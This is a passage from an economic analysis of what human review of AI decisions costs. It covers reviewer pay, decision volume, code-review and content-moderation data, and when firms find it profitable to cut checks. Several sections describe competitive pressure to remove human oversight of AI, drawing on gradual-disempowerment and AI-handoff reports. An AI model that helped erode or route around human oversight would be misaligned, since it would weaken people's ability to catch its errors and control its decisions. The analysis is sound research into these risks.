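In the long run in Restrepo's model, the computing needed for each kind of work stops falling, and both pay and the value of a unit of computing settle at constant levels. People still have jobs and on average earn more than before AGI, but their pay no longer grows with the economy. Growth comes from adding computers, so no expanding industry has to bid workers away from review. Labour's share of income falls towards zero.

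He separates bottleneck work, without which the economy can't keep growing, from supplementary work, which it could keep at a fixed amount without serious harm. In the model, all bottleneck work is eventually automated, but firms may leave some supplementary work to people, possibly including customer support and judicial work. The pay for that work still can't stay above the cost of the computing that could replace the people doing it, because firms would then automate it.

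By his own figures, the limit seems a long way off. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second, and a human brain's at between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains would have between 80,000 and 8 million times the capacity of all computers. If computing capacity doubled every year, it would match those brains in 16 to 23 years. The comparison is rough, because software may need far less computing than a brain for a narrow job such as checking a claim. Reviewers could therefore face competition much sooner than workers in general.

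A law that requires a person to check each decision breaks his first assumption, because no amount of computing can satisfy the law. Such a law protects the number of review jobs, but reviewers' pay depends on who is allowed to do the work. If anyone can review, people who have lost other work will take these jobs until the pay is no better than in the other jobs open to them, where machines limit pay. If only licensed specialists can review, and the number of decisions grows faster than the number of specialists, their pay can keep rising.

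Catalini and colleagues reject Restrepo's conclusion. They argue that human reviewers will remain essential because an AI checker tends to share the blind spots of the AI system it checks. But in their model, firms can use whichever check is cheaper. If a firm accepts an AI check for 50 cents, that price limits what it will pay a person, even if the AI check is worse. Reviewers' pay therefore depends on what firms will accept as a substitute, and firms can accept one well before it is good enough.

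Reviewers may also speed up their own replacement, because each correction they record can serve as training data. Catalini and colleagues call this the codifier's curse. A single reviewer who refused to record corrections would lose pay now and change little, because others would keep supplying the data. Catalini and colleagues' model implies that reviewers who can't coordinate will keep working until the software can work without them.

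### More people who can do the work

Workers who lose their jobs to AI may look for work checking it. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) finds that firms tend to start by automating jobs that pay workers more than they could earn elsewhere. Suppose a claims handler earns $40 an hour and could earn $30 in the next best job. Replacing the handler saves the insurer $40 an hour in wages. The handler loses $10 an hour and would accept a review job at anything over $30. Baumol's cellist could threaten to leave for a better-paid job, but the handler now has less bargaining power because the best alternative to review work pays $30 instead of $40.

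Displaced workers don't push down reviewers' pay if they have good offers elsewhere. *The Skill Content of AI* (Wong, 2026) describes how IKEA introduced a chatbot in 2021 that was soon answering about 47 per cent of customers' questions. The company retrained 8,500 call-centre workers as interior design advisers, and the new service brought in about €1.3 billion.

Firms can also move review to countries where wages are lower. If the insurer could hire equally good reviewers abroad for $8 an hour, a check would cost 40 cents instead of $2.00. This would lower the cost only once, because pay would then follow the other country's economy, which may be growing faster. If pay there rose by 6 per cent a year and pay at home by 2 per cent, the gap would close after about 42 years. Language, licensing rules and the privacy of claimants' files also limit which checks can go abroad. Sending review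 to another firm doesn't guarantee a saving, either. In the Swedish breast-screening study, a reading by an outside company cost nearly 80 per cent more than one by the hospital's own radiologists.

The next table follows the insurer's million claims for ten years under different assumptions about pay, with 3-minute checks on every claim and the machine at 2 cents. All the figures are invented:

| What happens to reviewers' pay | Hourly cost after ten years | Cost of a claim | Review's share |
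|---|---|---|---|
| Experts are scarce and pay grows 4% a year | $59.21 | $2.98 | 99% |
| Pay follows the economy at 2% a year | $48.76 | $2.46 | 99% |
| Pay stands still | $40.00 | $2.02 | 99% |
| Review moves abroad at $8, and pay there grows 4% a year | $11.84 | $0.61 | 97% |
| An AI check for 50 cents limits pay | $10.00 | $0.52 | 96% |

The insurer pays almost six times as much per claim in the top row as in the bottom one. Review takes nearly all of the cost in every row, so the fourth premise's arithmetic holds even if the wage premise is false. But the steady rise in the cost of each review, which gave the cost disease its name, would disappear.

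### What records of pay and employment show

Recent evidence covers workers in jobs exposed to AI, some of whom review its output. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19 per cent below that of their peers. An earlier version of the study reported a 16 per cent decline, which Catalini and colleagues cite as evidence that beginners are losing the work that would have taught them to check. The study measures employment, not pay, and a shortage of experienced reviewers would take years to affect pay.

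In May 2026 Wong summarised two studies from 2025, by Hampole and colleagues and by Humlum and Vestergaard. Both found that AI had essentially no effect on the earnings of senior workers in exposed occupations up to 2024, while firms hired fewer early-career workers. So there was no sign that scarcity was raising experienced workers' pay or that AI was holding it down. The data end before the release of the AI systems that firms now use.

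Freund and Mann (2025) modelled the effect of language models on wages and concluded that an occupation's average is a poor guide to what happens to any one worker in it. Two engineers with the same job title may do very different amounts of reviewing.

The studies of review costs give reviewers' pay at a single date, so they can't show whether it is keeping up with other pay. The price of an hour of review varies with the occupation. Expert review in GDPval cost about $47 an hour at median American wages, while a radiologist's hour cost €79 at the Swedish hospital and about £71, based on salary, in the British screening model.

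Longer records exist for other kinds of stagnant work. Helland and Tabarrok found that spending per American teacher, which is mostly pay and benefits, grew by about 1.5 per cent a year in real terms. Teachers shared in the economy's growth even though a lesson took as long as ever. Musicians fared worse, according to New Music USA.

Wong cites estimates that since 1950 the prices of health care, education and personal services have risen 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points a year faster than those of consumer goods. At those rates, a check that costs $2.00 today would cost between $2.12 and $2.28 in ten years if the prices of consumer goods stayed the same. The estimates cover whole industries, which also buy buildings and equipment, so they are only a rough guide to pay.

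### Which reviewers the premise fits

The premise fits best where review is a small part of a well-paid job. At the Norwegian breast centres, reading screening images took at most 9 per cent of radiologists' working time. Hospitals have to pay enough to keep people who also carry out follow-up tests and advise other doctors, so the price of an hour of reading follows the pay for the whole job. Imas counts more than 870 AI radiology tools approved by the American regulator, and argues that they help radiologists without replacing them. Radiologists also need years of training, which keeps out workers displaced from other jobs.

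Software engineers are in a similar position as long as firms want them for other work. Someone who can judge a code change can usually write one, so a firm that underpays its reviewers will lose them to firms that want engineers to write code. But AI could also reduce demand for that work. Catalini and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found less demand for freelance coding after AI tools arrived. If the same thing happened to permanent jobs, engineers' pay for reviewing would fall along with other engineers' pay.

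Pay may rise more for reviewers who meet the person affected by a decision. Wong argues that AI systems learn from records, and that no record contains what it is like to notice that a patient has stopped listening. In his model, as AI makes other work cheaper, people spend more on tasks that need this kind of skill, and its price rises because few people can supply it. This effect, which he calls a Baumol channel, would benefit a caseworker who hears a claimant's objections in person but do little for someone who compares documents. Paralegals and office clerks score low on Wong's index of how much occupations involve caring for, coordinating or persuading people.

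His conclusion depends on the claim that no amount of computing can make up for missing experience. Restrepo assumes that enough computing can, and suggests that patients would choose an AI system that performed like a team of the world's best therapists. If Restrepo is right, the caseworker's advantage lasts only until that much computing becomes cheap, unless the law requires a human or the claimant insists on one.

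The premise that reviewers' pay follows the wider economy is weakest for full-time reviewers whom firms can train quickly, such as many content moderators, the insurer's claims reviewers and data annotators, who label examples for AI systems. Their pay follows that of other jobs needing similar qualifications, because those are the jobs they could leave for, and employers can often hire displaced workers or move the work abroad. Annotators face the codifier's curse most directly, because the labels they sell are the training data for software that may replace them.

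## How growth in the number of decisions changes the bill

An organisation's yearly spending on review depends on the cost of each check and on how many checks people make:

yearly review bill = N × r × t × w

Reviewers work N × r × t hours, and multiplying those hours by the wage gives the bill. For the insurer, the hours are 50,000 and the bill is $2 million.

As long as the insurer receives a million claims a year and checks them the same way, the bill can grow only when w rises. If pay rises by 2 per cent a year, the bill reaches $2.44 million after ten years and $2.97 million after twenty. The hours stay at 50,000, so the insurer still needs about 31 reviewers. Breast screening is close to this case, because the number of examinations depends mainly on how many women are of eligible age, and cheaper software does not lead to more examinations.

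### Whether growing incomes cover the cost

Baumol told people who worried about the rising cost of stagnant work that a society can keep buying it, because the growth that makes it more expensive also raises incomes. In the earlier example, the quartet's performance costs three hours' pay both before and after wages double, while the price of a radio falls from an hour's pay to half an hour's. People can therefore buy as many performances as before and have more left over for radios.

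Danco (2025), in *Why AC is cheap, but AC repair is a luxury*, written for an investment firm, argues that data centres pay technicians well to install cooling, so technicians charge households more for repairs, and households can pay because the economy as a whole has grown richer. He offers no data, but the arithmetic holds for review too. If a worker and a reviewer both earn $40 an hour, the worker can pay for a 3-minute check with 3 minutes' work, and this is still true after ten years in which all pay grows at the same rate.

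The reply assumes that each person needs about as many checks as before. If ten times as many AI decisions affect each customer and a human reviewer checks them all, the checks cost half an hour's pay. Income growth makes up for a rise in w but not for a rise in N.

A firm does not necessarily get richer when society as a whole does. Suppose the insurer takes in $4.00 per claim to cover handling. If that income grows with wages, it reaches $4.88 after ten years, and the check still costs half of it, $2.44 instead of the original $2.00. If competition instead pushes income per claim down to the cost of handling, about $2.46 including 2 cents for the machine, review costs 99 per cent of that income. The insurer still covers its costs as long as its rivals pay for the same checks. If rivals who check less push income down to $1.00 per claim, the insurer loses $1.46 on each one.

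Income per decision can also fall because the same customer causes more decisions. If a video platform earns $50 a year in advertising from each user and pays people $40 an hour to spend 30 seconds checking each upload, a user who posts 10 videos a year costs it $3.33 in review, or 7 per cent of its income from that user. If AI tools help the same user to post 100 videos a year, review costs $33, or 67 per cent. If pay and advertising income then both grew by 2 per cent a year for ten years, and the user still posted 100 videos a year, review would still take 67 per cent.

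### How the price of a decision limits volume

When something gets cheaper to use, people usually use more of it. Economists call this the Jevons effect, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal as it got better at producing and using it. The effect is large when demand responds strongly to price, which the price elasticity ε measures. If price falls from u₀ to u, the number of decisions grows from N₀ to

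N = N₀ × (u₀ / u)^ε

At ε = 1, halving the price doubles the number of decisions, and total spending stays the same.

Claims may seem a poor example, since people don't have more accidents because claims are cheaper to handle. But an insurer with lower handling costs can cover small losses, such as a cracked phone screen, that used to cost more to process than to pay out. Suppose the insurer charges exactly what a claim costs to decide. The price starts at $4.00, and as the machine cost falls towards zero, the price falls towards the $2.00 that a check costs. It can't fall below that while a person checks every claim for 3 minutes. Since review was half of the original cost, the price can at most halve. More generally, if review's share was s₀ at the start, the number of decisions can grow at most by the factor

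(1 / s₀)^ε

The review bill grows by the same factor. For the insurer, the limits are:

| Price elasticity (ε) | Most claims a year | Review hours | Review bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 million | 50,000 | $2.0 million |
| 0.5 | 1.4 million | 71,000 | $2.8 million |
| 1 | 2.0 million | 100,000 | $4.0 million |
| 1.33 | 2.5 million | 126,000 | $5.0 million |
| 2 | 4.0 million | 200,000 | $8.0 million |

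The row for 1.33 is based on computing, a well-known case of demand growing rapidly as prices fall. Danco writes that the price of a transistor has fallen about a billionfold since 1965, and that people now use trillions of times more computing. If a billionfold fall in price brought a trillionfold rise in use, ε would be about 1.33. This estimate is crude because incomes also grew and engineers found new uses for computers over the same years. Even if demand for claims decisions were that responsive, full review would limit the increase to two and a half times.

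Volume can grow more when the machine accounts for a larger share of the original cost. In the earlier example, an AI agent's run costs $3,000 and needs $200 of an engineer's time, so review is only a sixteenth of the total. At ε = 1, as the machine's cost falls towards zero, the company could end up ordering 16 times as many jobs and paying 16 times as much for review. If review already takes 99 per cent of the cost, cheaper machines can add hardly any volume.

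When an insurer checks a smaller share of its claims, the price per claim falls and the number of claims rises. Suppose the machine costs 2 cents per claim, ε is 1 and people check every claim. The insurer then decides about 2 million claims a year and spends $3.96 million on review. If it checks one claim in twenty, the price drops from $2.02 to 12 cents, the number of claims rises to 33 million, and review costs $3.33 million. A 95 per cent cut in the review rate therefore reduces the review bill by 16 per cent. A tool that makes reviewers faster also lowers the price and brings in more claims, and at ε = 1 it leaves reviewers' total hours almost unchanged.

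These calculations assume that the insurer passes on all of its savings. If it keeps some as profit, the price falls by less and volume grows by less.

### When price does not limit volume

The limit also assumes that whoever causes a decision pays for its review, but someone who submits a claim usually doesn't. Suppose the software that writes and sends a claim used to cost the sender $2.00 and now costs 2 cents, while the insurer pays $2.00 to check each claim. The sender's price has fallen 100-fold, so with the elasticity of 1 that doubled the number of claims above, senders would submit 100 times as many. Checking them would take 5 million hours and cost $200 million a year.

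Open-source software shows how this happens. Volunteer maintainers look after the programs and review proposed changes, called pull requests, which anyone can submit for free. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey with 239 valid responses, 77.8 per cent of respondents reported more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects, and 57.7 per cent called the increase moderate or significant. Respondents also complained of low-effort AI submissions from newcomers. The survey measures impressions, and people who feel overloaded may be more likely to answer it.

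Making review cheaper may attract still more submissions. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) compares projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that switched on an AI reviewer with projects that did not. People sent more pull requests at first, and the number and size of those sent by automated accounts kept rising, as we would expect if a lower t raises N. A survey of 2,590 developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, found that those who used AI to review reported slightly more difficulty with review than those who didn't. This may only mean that people with too much to review turn to AI.

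AI agents also add volume by splitting one job into many decisions. A customer might ask an agent to get a damaged car repaired, and the agent compares garages, books one, orders parts and pays a deposit. If it makes 20 decisions and a person checks each for 3 minutes, the review takes an hour and costs $40. The customer is buying one repair, so the price of each decision hardly affects their choice.

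Some decisions were not worth making before AI. At a machine cost of 2 cents per decision, the insurer could reassess a million policies every week for about $1 million a year. The formula (1 / s₀)^ε does not cover such decisions, because it multiplies an existing volume, which here is zero. Checking all 52 million reassessments would cost $104 million a year, so the insurer would probably make them only if it could leave most of them unchecked.

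Any of these could multiply the number of decisions, largely regardless of what review costs. If the insurer's claims grow tenfold and it still checks all of them, review takes 500,000 hours a year, or about 310 full-time reviewers, and costs $20 million. The machine's share of the work costs $200,000.

### A company that doubled its output of code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best record of rising volume inside one firm. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company with several hundred engineers, from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests inside a company work as they do in open source, except that colleagues review them and merging means accepting them into the product. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per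 engineer within a year.

The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, which implies that the number of active developers grew about 1.5-fold. The number of reviewers also grew only 1.5-fold, so pull requests per reviewer doubled.

Not all of the increase is due to AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with that of coworkers in the same months. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised output 1.46-fold by April 2026, but the size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start. The company also paid for unlimited use of the tools, and He and colleagues regard its gains as an upper limit for other firms.

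The company did not review the extra work as it had reviewed the old:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests that people approved without comment stayed at about half. The shares they reviewed and commented on fell, but the total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, so people still reviewed about 2.4 times as many as before and commented on 1.7 times as many. There were 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each commented on only slightly more pull requests on average. This fits the finding that the typical reviewer's commented reviews stayed at about three a month while silent approvals doubled.

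He and his colleagues measured how long pull requests took to get through review, but not how long reviewers spent reading. After the target was set, AI-written pull requests took about 20 per cent longer from the first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. They received about 9 per cent more comments from people but went through no more rounds of revision. The slowest tenth of commented pull requests took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the surge, 114 at its peak and 73 in 2026. These delays probably come mostly from queues, and a pull request that waits a day longer may take no more of reviewers' time, so we can't infer from the delays whether t rose. But the typical pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which gave each reviewer more to read.

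*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that, on GitHub, pull requests written by AI agents merged sooner than those written by people in every month it covered. The gap also appeared when merge times were calculated project by project. People reviewed a smaller share of the AI-written pull requests, although that share was growing. Less review may explain the faster merging, but the study does not establish the cause.

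The company's figures also go against the first premise of the cost-disease argument, that the machine's part keeps getting cheaper. Spending on Claude Code, the AI coding tool that most of its developers used, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or from roughly $1.60 to $19 per pull request. If an engineer paid $100 an hour took 12 minutes to review a pull request, the review would cost about as much as the machine did in April 2026, but 12 times as much as it did in July 2025. Developers had given the tools far more to do, so c rose even though the price of a given piece of work was falling.

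The company did not undo merged changes at a higher rate, and developers were no more likely to have to fix AI-written changes soon afterwards. Neither measure would capture a fault that surfaces months later.

### More code than finished software

When volume grows, the organisation's income may not grow with it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, compared more than 100,000 GitHub developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier who had not. For developers who used all three generations of tools, from automatic completion to agents that work alone, they estimate these increases:

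| Stage of the work | Output with AI tools compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions ready for users) | 1.3 times |

If both estimates applied to the same team, each release to users would involve about 1.9 times as many pull requests for reviewers to read. A team that reviewed them all as carefully as before would spend about 1.9 times as much on review per release, even if nobody's pay changed. If review time grew in proportion to the number of lines, the team would spend about 13 times as much. These ratios are rough because the estimate for releases covers only developers who had published some before, and the tools that work alone can't publish releases themselves.

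Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which every piece of AI output needs some human effort before it counts. If a person can review two changes an hour and has 100 hours, an agent can contribute at most 200 changes, however many it writes. At each stage, work from the stage before combines with human effort, and they estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two, σ, at 0.25. They put θ, the weight of the earlier stage's work, at 0.75. If the earlier stage's output grows without limit and the human effort stays the same, the next stage's output grows at most by the factor

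(1 − θ)^(σ / (σ − 1)) = 0.25^(−1/3) ≈ 1.59

An unlimited supply of code would raise the number of finished files by at most 59 per cent. Applied to the remaining stages, the formula predicts that releases would rise by only about 9 per cent, unless AI also helps with those stages. Agents do help, since they write whole pull requests, and the number of pull requests grew by more than the formula predicts.

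In the formula, as in the insurer's price floor, a step that needs a fixed amount of human time limits the benefit of making earlier steps cheaper. But unreviewed work has no value in the model, so no one in it would merge a change without reading it. At the company with the doubling target, nearly a third of pull requests went through without human review.

Demirer and colleagues found more new apps on three of the four marketplaces they studied, but no increase on any of them in the use of new apps during their first three months. The apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. Until use grows, a firm whose income depends on it has more code to review and little more money to pay for the review. Baumol's reply does not hold for such a firm, even if its customers' incomes are growing.

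### Videos and moderators

Uploading a video to TikTok is free, so price doesn't limit the number of decisions its moderation system has to make. People published more than 42.2 billion videos there between April and June 2026, according to allAfrica's *TikTok Removes Over 750,000 Videos for Platform Violations in Kenya*. Having a person check each one for 30 seconds would take about 350 million hours, or about 880,000 people working full-time for those three months.

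TikTok removed about 188.3 million videos in the second quarter, 97.4 per cent of them by automated systems. IT-Online's *TikTok removed over 1-million SA videos in Q1* (2026) reported 184.0 million removals in the previous quarter, 178.0 million of them automated. Total removals rose by about 4 million, while non-automated removals fell from 6 million to about 5 million. TikTok also restored 6.3 million videos after appeals in the second quarter. If a person spent just one minute on each of those appeals, the reviews would have taken about 105,000 hours.

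European Union law requires platforms to publish figures on the content they remove. TikTok removed almost 21.2 million items there for breaking its rules in the second half of 2024, according to The Star's *TikTok reaches 159 million monthly active users in Europe* (2025), and 27.8 million in the first half of 2025, according to TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025). Removals grew by 31 per cent, while the number of users grew by only 6 per cent. The total for the second half of 2025 was about 112 million, but it included comments for the first time, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, so most of the jump may reflect the new way of counting.

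Over roughly the same period, the number of people moderating TikTok content in the EU fell. Social Media Today gives 6,354 in the report of October 2024 and 3,738 in the report on the first half of 2026, a drop of 41 per cent. Falling pay can't explain the drop in reviewers, and TikTok was making more decisions, so people must now review a smaller share of them or spend less time on each. The reports don't show which, and they count removals, whereas moderators also review videos they leave up.

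### How much of the bill comes from wages

Each part of the formula multiplies the bill, so we can separate wages from volume. The table shows the insurer's position after ten years in which pay grows by 2 per cent a year and the machine cost falls to almost nothing, with people still checking every claim for 3 minutes:

| What happens to volume | Claims a year | Review hours | Review bill |
|---|---|---|---|
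| It stays the same | 1.0 million | 50,000 | $2.44 million |
| Price limits it, with ε = 1 | 1.64 million | 82,000 | $4.00 million |
| It grows tenfold whatever the price | 10 million | 500,000 | $24.4 million |

When volume stays the same, higher wages cause the whole $440,000 increase. When price limits volume and ε is 1, customers spend $4 million in total whatever a claim costs, so higher wages reduce the number of claims they buy. Without wage growth, they would have bought 2 million.

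With ten times the volume, the bill is $22.4 million higher than at the start. Volume alone would have added $18 million and wages alone $440,000. The other $3.9 million arises because the insurer also pays the higher wage for the additional hours. At 2 per cent a year, wage growth alone would take 116 years to raise the bill tenfold.

The software company's volume grew 3.1-fold in little more than a year. If pay rose by 2 per cent in that time, reviewing every pull request as before would have cost 3.16 times as much, with nearly all of the increase due to volume. The company's extra reviewers were already on the payroll or were hired as it grew. An industry whose volume grew that fast might have to raise pay to attract reviewers, in which case part of the increase in w would also be due to volume.

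## When the cost of review leads firms to cut it

The last step in the argument is that firms cut review once it makes up most of the cost of a decision. This does not follow from the cost share alone, because a check can account for 99 per cent of the cost and still save more than it costs. A firm that pays for its own mistakes compares the price of a check with the losses the check prevents. Write p for the share of decisions that the AI system gets wrong, d for the share of those errors that a reviewer catches, and L for what the firm loses on each error that gets through. A check pays for itself when

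d × p × L > t × w

Suppose a wrong decision costs the insurer $300 in complaints and corrected payments, the AI system gets 2 per cent of claims wrong, and a 3-minute check catches half of the errors. (Earlier examples assumed 80 per cent, and the lower figure allows for tired reviewers.) A check then prevents an average loss of $3.00 and costs $2.00, so the insurer gains $1.00 per claim, or $1 million a year. A modest change in any of the figures reverses the result:

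| Errors caught (d) | Error rate (p) | Loss per error (L) | Loss a check prevents | Cost of a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | $300 | $3.00 | $2.00 |
| 50% | 1% | $300 | $1.50 | $2.00 |
| 50% | 2% | $100 | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| 30% | 2% | $300 | $1.80 | $2.00 |

The machine cost c does not appear in the condition because the insurer pays it whether or not anyone checks the claim. As c falls, review becomes a larger share of the cost, but each check still gains the insurer $1.00. The number of decisions N does not appear either, because with ten million claims, review would cost ten times as much and prevent ten times the losses.

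*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves an equivalent rule for software that reads financial documents. A person should check an item only if the probability that the software got it right is below

1 − (error rate left after review) − (cost of a check / loss per error)

For the insurer, this threshold is 1 − 0.01 − $2.00 / $300, or 98.3 per cent. The AI system decides 98 per cent of claims correctly, which is less than the threshold, so review pays. The threshold differs between decisions because the loss per error varies. If an error costs less than $2.00, a $2.00 check never pays for itself, however unreliable the software is.

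The cost disease affects the condition by raising w. If pay grows by 2 per cent a year, the cost of a check reaches $3.00 after about 20 years, and review no longer saves the insurer money. But if the $300 loss consists mainly of staff time spent on complaints, it grows at the same rate as the cost of the check, and the insurer's choice never changes.

Cheaper AI can also make human review unprofitable by reducing errors. With computing almost free, the insurer might have a second AI system check every claim. If that system caught 40 per cent of the errors, the error rate would fall to 1.2 per cent and a human check would prevent only $1.80 in losses. The lower error rate, not review's share of the cost, would then give the insurer a good reason to drop the human check.

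### Choosing which decisions to check

A firm that gains from checking every decision may gain more by dropping most of the checks. In the earlier example, a second AI system picked out the tenth of claims that contained 70 per cent of the errors. The error rate is 14 per cent in that doubtful tenth and about 0.7 per cent in the rest. A 3-minute check that catches half of the errors prevents an average of $21.00 in losses on a doubtful claim, but only $1.00 on one of the others. Checking every claim gains the insurer $1 million a year, while checking only the doubtful tenth gains it $1.9 million.

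*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves in general that a firm with time for a fixed number of reviews does best to use them on the cases with the largest expected saving, and that each additional review saves less than the one before.

Reviewers can also make decisions worse. When a reviewer's decision replaces the AI system's, accuracy improves only if the reviewer is right more often than the system on the same cases. A reviewer who is right 95 per cent of the time would improve accuracy on the doubtful claims, where the system is right 86 per cent of the time, but reduce it on the other claims, where the system is right 99.3 per cent of the time.

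### A rival that checks nothing

Suppose another insurer uses the same AI system and has nobody check its decisions. As the machine gets cheaper, the gap between the two insurers looks very different in relative terms and in dollars:

| Machine cost per claim | Cost with review | Rival's cost | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $4.00 | $2.00 | 2 | $2.00 |
| $0.20 | $2.20 | $0.20 | 11 | $2.00 |
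| $0.02 | $2.02 | $0.02 | 101 | $2.00 |

Customers respond to the ratio or the difference depending on what they are buying. Someone who pays $500 a year for insurance and makes one claim every ten years would save 20 cents a year by switching to the rival. A company that buys decisions in bulk, such as a website that pays a contractor to screen posts, would pay $2.02 million for a million reviewed decisions or $20,000 for a million unreviewed ones. It would probably need a strong reason to choose review.

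The table leaves out the cost of mistakes. With the machine at 2 cents, the total cost of a claim, including errors, depends on how much of each $300 loss the firm has to pay:

| Part of each loss the firm pays | Total with review | Total without review |
|---|---|---|
| $300 | $5.02 | $6.02 |
| $200 | $4.02 | $4.02 |
| $100 | $3.02 | $2.02 |

A rival that pays for all of its errors has higher costs than the insurer that checks its AI's decisions. It can still undercut the insurer for a while, because a wrong decision may not lead to a complaint or lawsuit for months. A new firm might win many customers before it has to pay for its errors.

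If firms pay only $100 of each $300 loss and claimants bear the rest, dropping review saves a firm $1.00 per claim and costs claimants $2.00. Catalini and colleagues call this kind of unchecked deployment a "Trojan Horse" externality. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026) reports that Catalini wants liability rules that keep reckless firms from outcompeting careful ones.

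The number of competitors can matter too. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) presents a model in which competition leads firms to automate more than is good for them collectively, and the problem is worst in industries with many small firms. The model is about layoffs, but similar reasoning applies to review if errors damage trust in a whole industry. Suppose each wrong decision costs insurers $300 in lost business, and one check in 100 prevents a wrong decision. An insurer with no competitors would bear the whole loss, so each check would save it $3.00 on average. If ten insurers shared the loss equally, each check would save the insurer that paid for it only 30 cents.

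### Budgets, targets and waiting

If the insurer's claims grow tenfold, each check still prevents more in losses than it costs, so the insurer should raise its review budget from $2 million to $20 million. But the review department's budget may be fixed a year in advance, while the savings show up in the complaints department. With $2 million, reviewers could spend 18 seconds on each of the ten million claims and, by Lijo's search formula, would catch about 7 per cent of the errors. If they instead spent 3 minutes on each claim in the most doubtful tenth, they would catch 35 per cent. Growth in volume causes the cut in both cases, but choosing the claims well makes it much less harmful.

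Review's share of the cost matters most when managers have to cut costs by a percentage. Suppose a manager must make claims handling 10 per cent cheaper. If a claim costs $4.00 to handle and the machine accounts for $2.00 of that, making the machine a fifth cheaper saves the required 40 cents. If a claim costs $2.02 and the machine accounts for only 2 cents, nearly all of the 20-cent saving has to come from review. The manager might skip one check in ten, which saves $200,000 a year but lets through errors that cost the insurer $300,000. The manager still meets the target if another department pays for the errors. This is a guess about how managers behave, and firms that have cut review have not published accounts detailed enough to test it.

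Review also makes people and machines wait. If the delay from one check costs the firm z, review saves the firm money only when d × p × L exceeds t × w + z. An engineer's 10-minute check of a code change costs about $17 at $100 an hour, but if the change waits a day for the check and the delay costs $200, the total cost is about $217.

Removing a delay can become more valuable as machines get faster, unlike saving $2.00 on a claim. Suppose an AI system does research in steps and has to wait 8 hours for a person's approval after each one. If the system takes 2 hours per step, removing the wait lets the firm complete five steps in the time one used to take. If it takes 12 minutes, the firm can complete 41. An insurer gains much less from removing the wait, because its AI system can decide other claims while one waits for a reviewer.

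Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) expect AI companies to remove people from one stage of work after another, because the stages that people still handle increasingly set the pace. They work at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, and wrote their report, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, to warn policymakers. They cite a figure from the AI company Anthropic that sessions with its model Claude spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input. This figure may overstate the cost of waiting, since a session can sit idle while its user does something more important.

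### Whether the pressure is inevitable

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that competition will push firms to give up human oversight. They expect AI systems to eventually make better and faster business decisions than people. Firms can copy an AI system for the price of computing, while a human expert needs years of training. Employers also pay taxes and social security on human labour that they do not pay on AI. As people come to expect automation, they have less reason to learn the skills it will replace. Firms that keep strict oversight would then probably be at a significant disadvantage, perhaps too great for them to compete.

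The argument does not depend on review's share of the cost, and it can apply even to firms that pay for all their errors. If the insurer's AI system improved until it got only 0.2 per cent of claims wrong, a check would prevent 30 cents in losses on average, and dropping it would be sensible. Kulveit and colleagues worry about what happens when most firms make such choices. They argue that the economy serves people largely because it needs their work and spending, and that people will lose influence over it as firms stop needing them. No firm records that loss of influence in its accounts, so L does not include it, and making firms pay for every wrong decision would not prevent it.

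Under the break-even condition, however, firms would drop routine checks long before important ones. If an error costs $1 million, a reviewer who catches half of the errors prevents an average of $1,000 in losses per decision even when the AI system is wrong only 0.2 per cent of the time. A firm would drop that check only if the reviewer could hardly ever catch an error. Kulveit and colleagues think reviewers may become that ineffective, because AI systems will work too fast, and on too large and complex a scale, for people to oversee them. The disagreement is largely about d, the share of errors that a person can still find.

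Whether firms cut review also depends on how far AI improves. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios of this kind, points out that they share an assumption of uninterrupted technological progress. If the insurer's AI system stopped improving at an error rate of 2 per cent, its reviewers would continue to save at least as much money as they cost.

Firms often cut review after a surge in work, as the software company did when its pull requests per developer doubled, which supports the view that pressure depends on volume. Volume doesn't appear in the break-even condition, but it can change the quantities that do. Reviewers with too much to read may catch fewer errors, and in the insurer's case a fall in d from 50 to 30 per cent would make the check unprofitable. A firm that needs many more reviewers quickly may also have to pay them more, and longer queues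 raise the cost of waiting.

If review instead depends on error rates and liability, we would expect firms to keep checking decisions whose errors are frequent and expensive for the firm itself, and to stop checking those whose errors are rare or whose losses fall on others. Courts and legislatures could then influence which checks firms keep by changing how much of L a firm pays. This assumes that firms know their error rates, but a firm usually learns its error rate by checking. If the insurer stopped all checks and a software update doubled the AI system's errors, the insurer might find out only when complaints arrived.

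### Rules that bind every competitor

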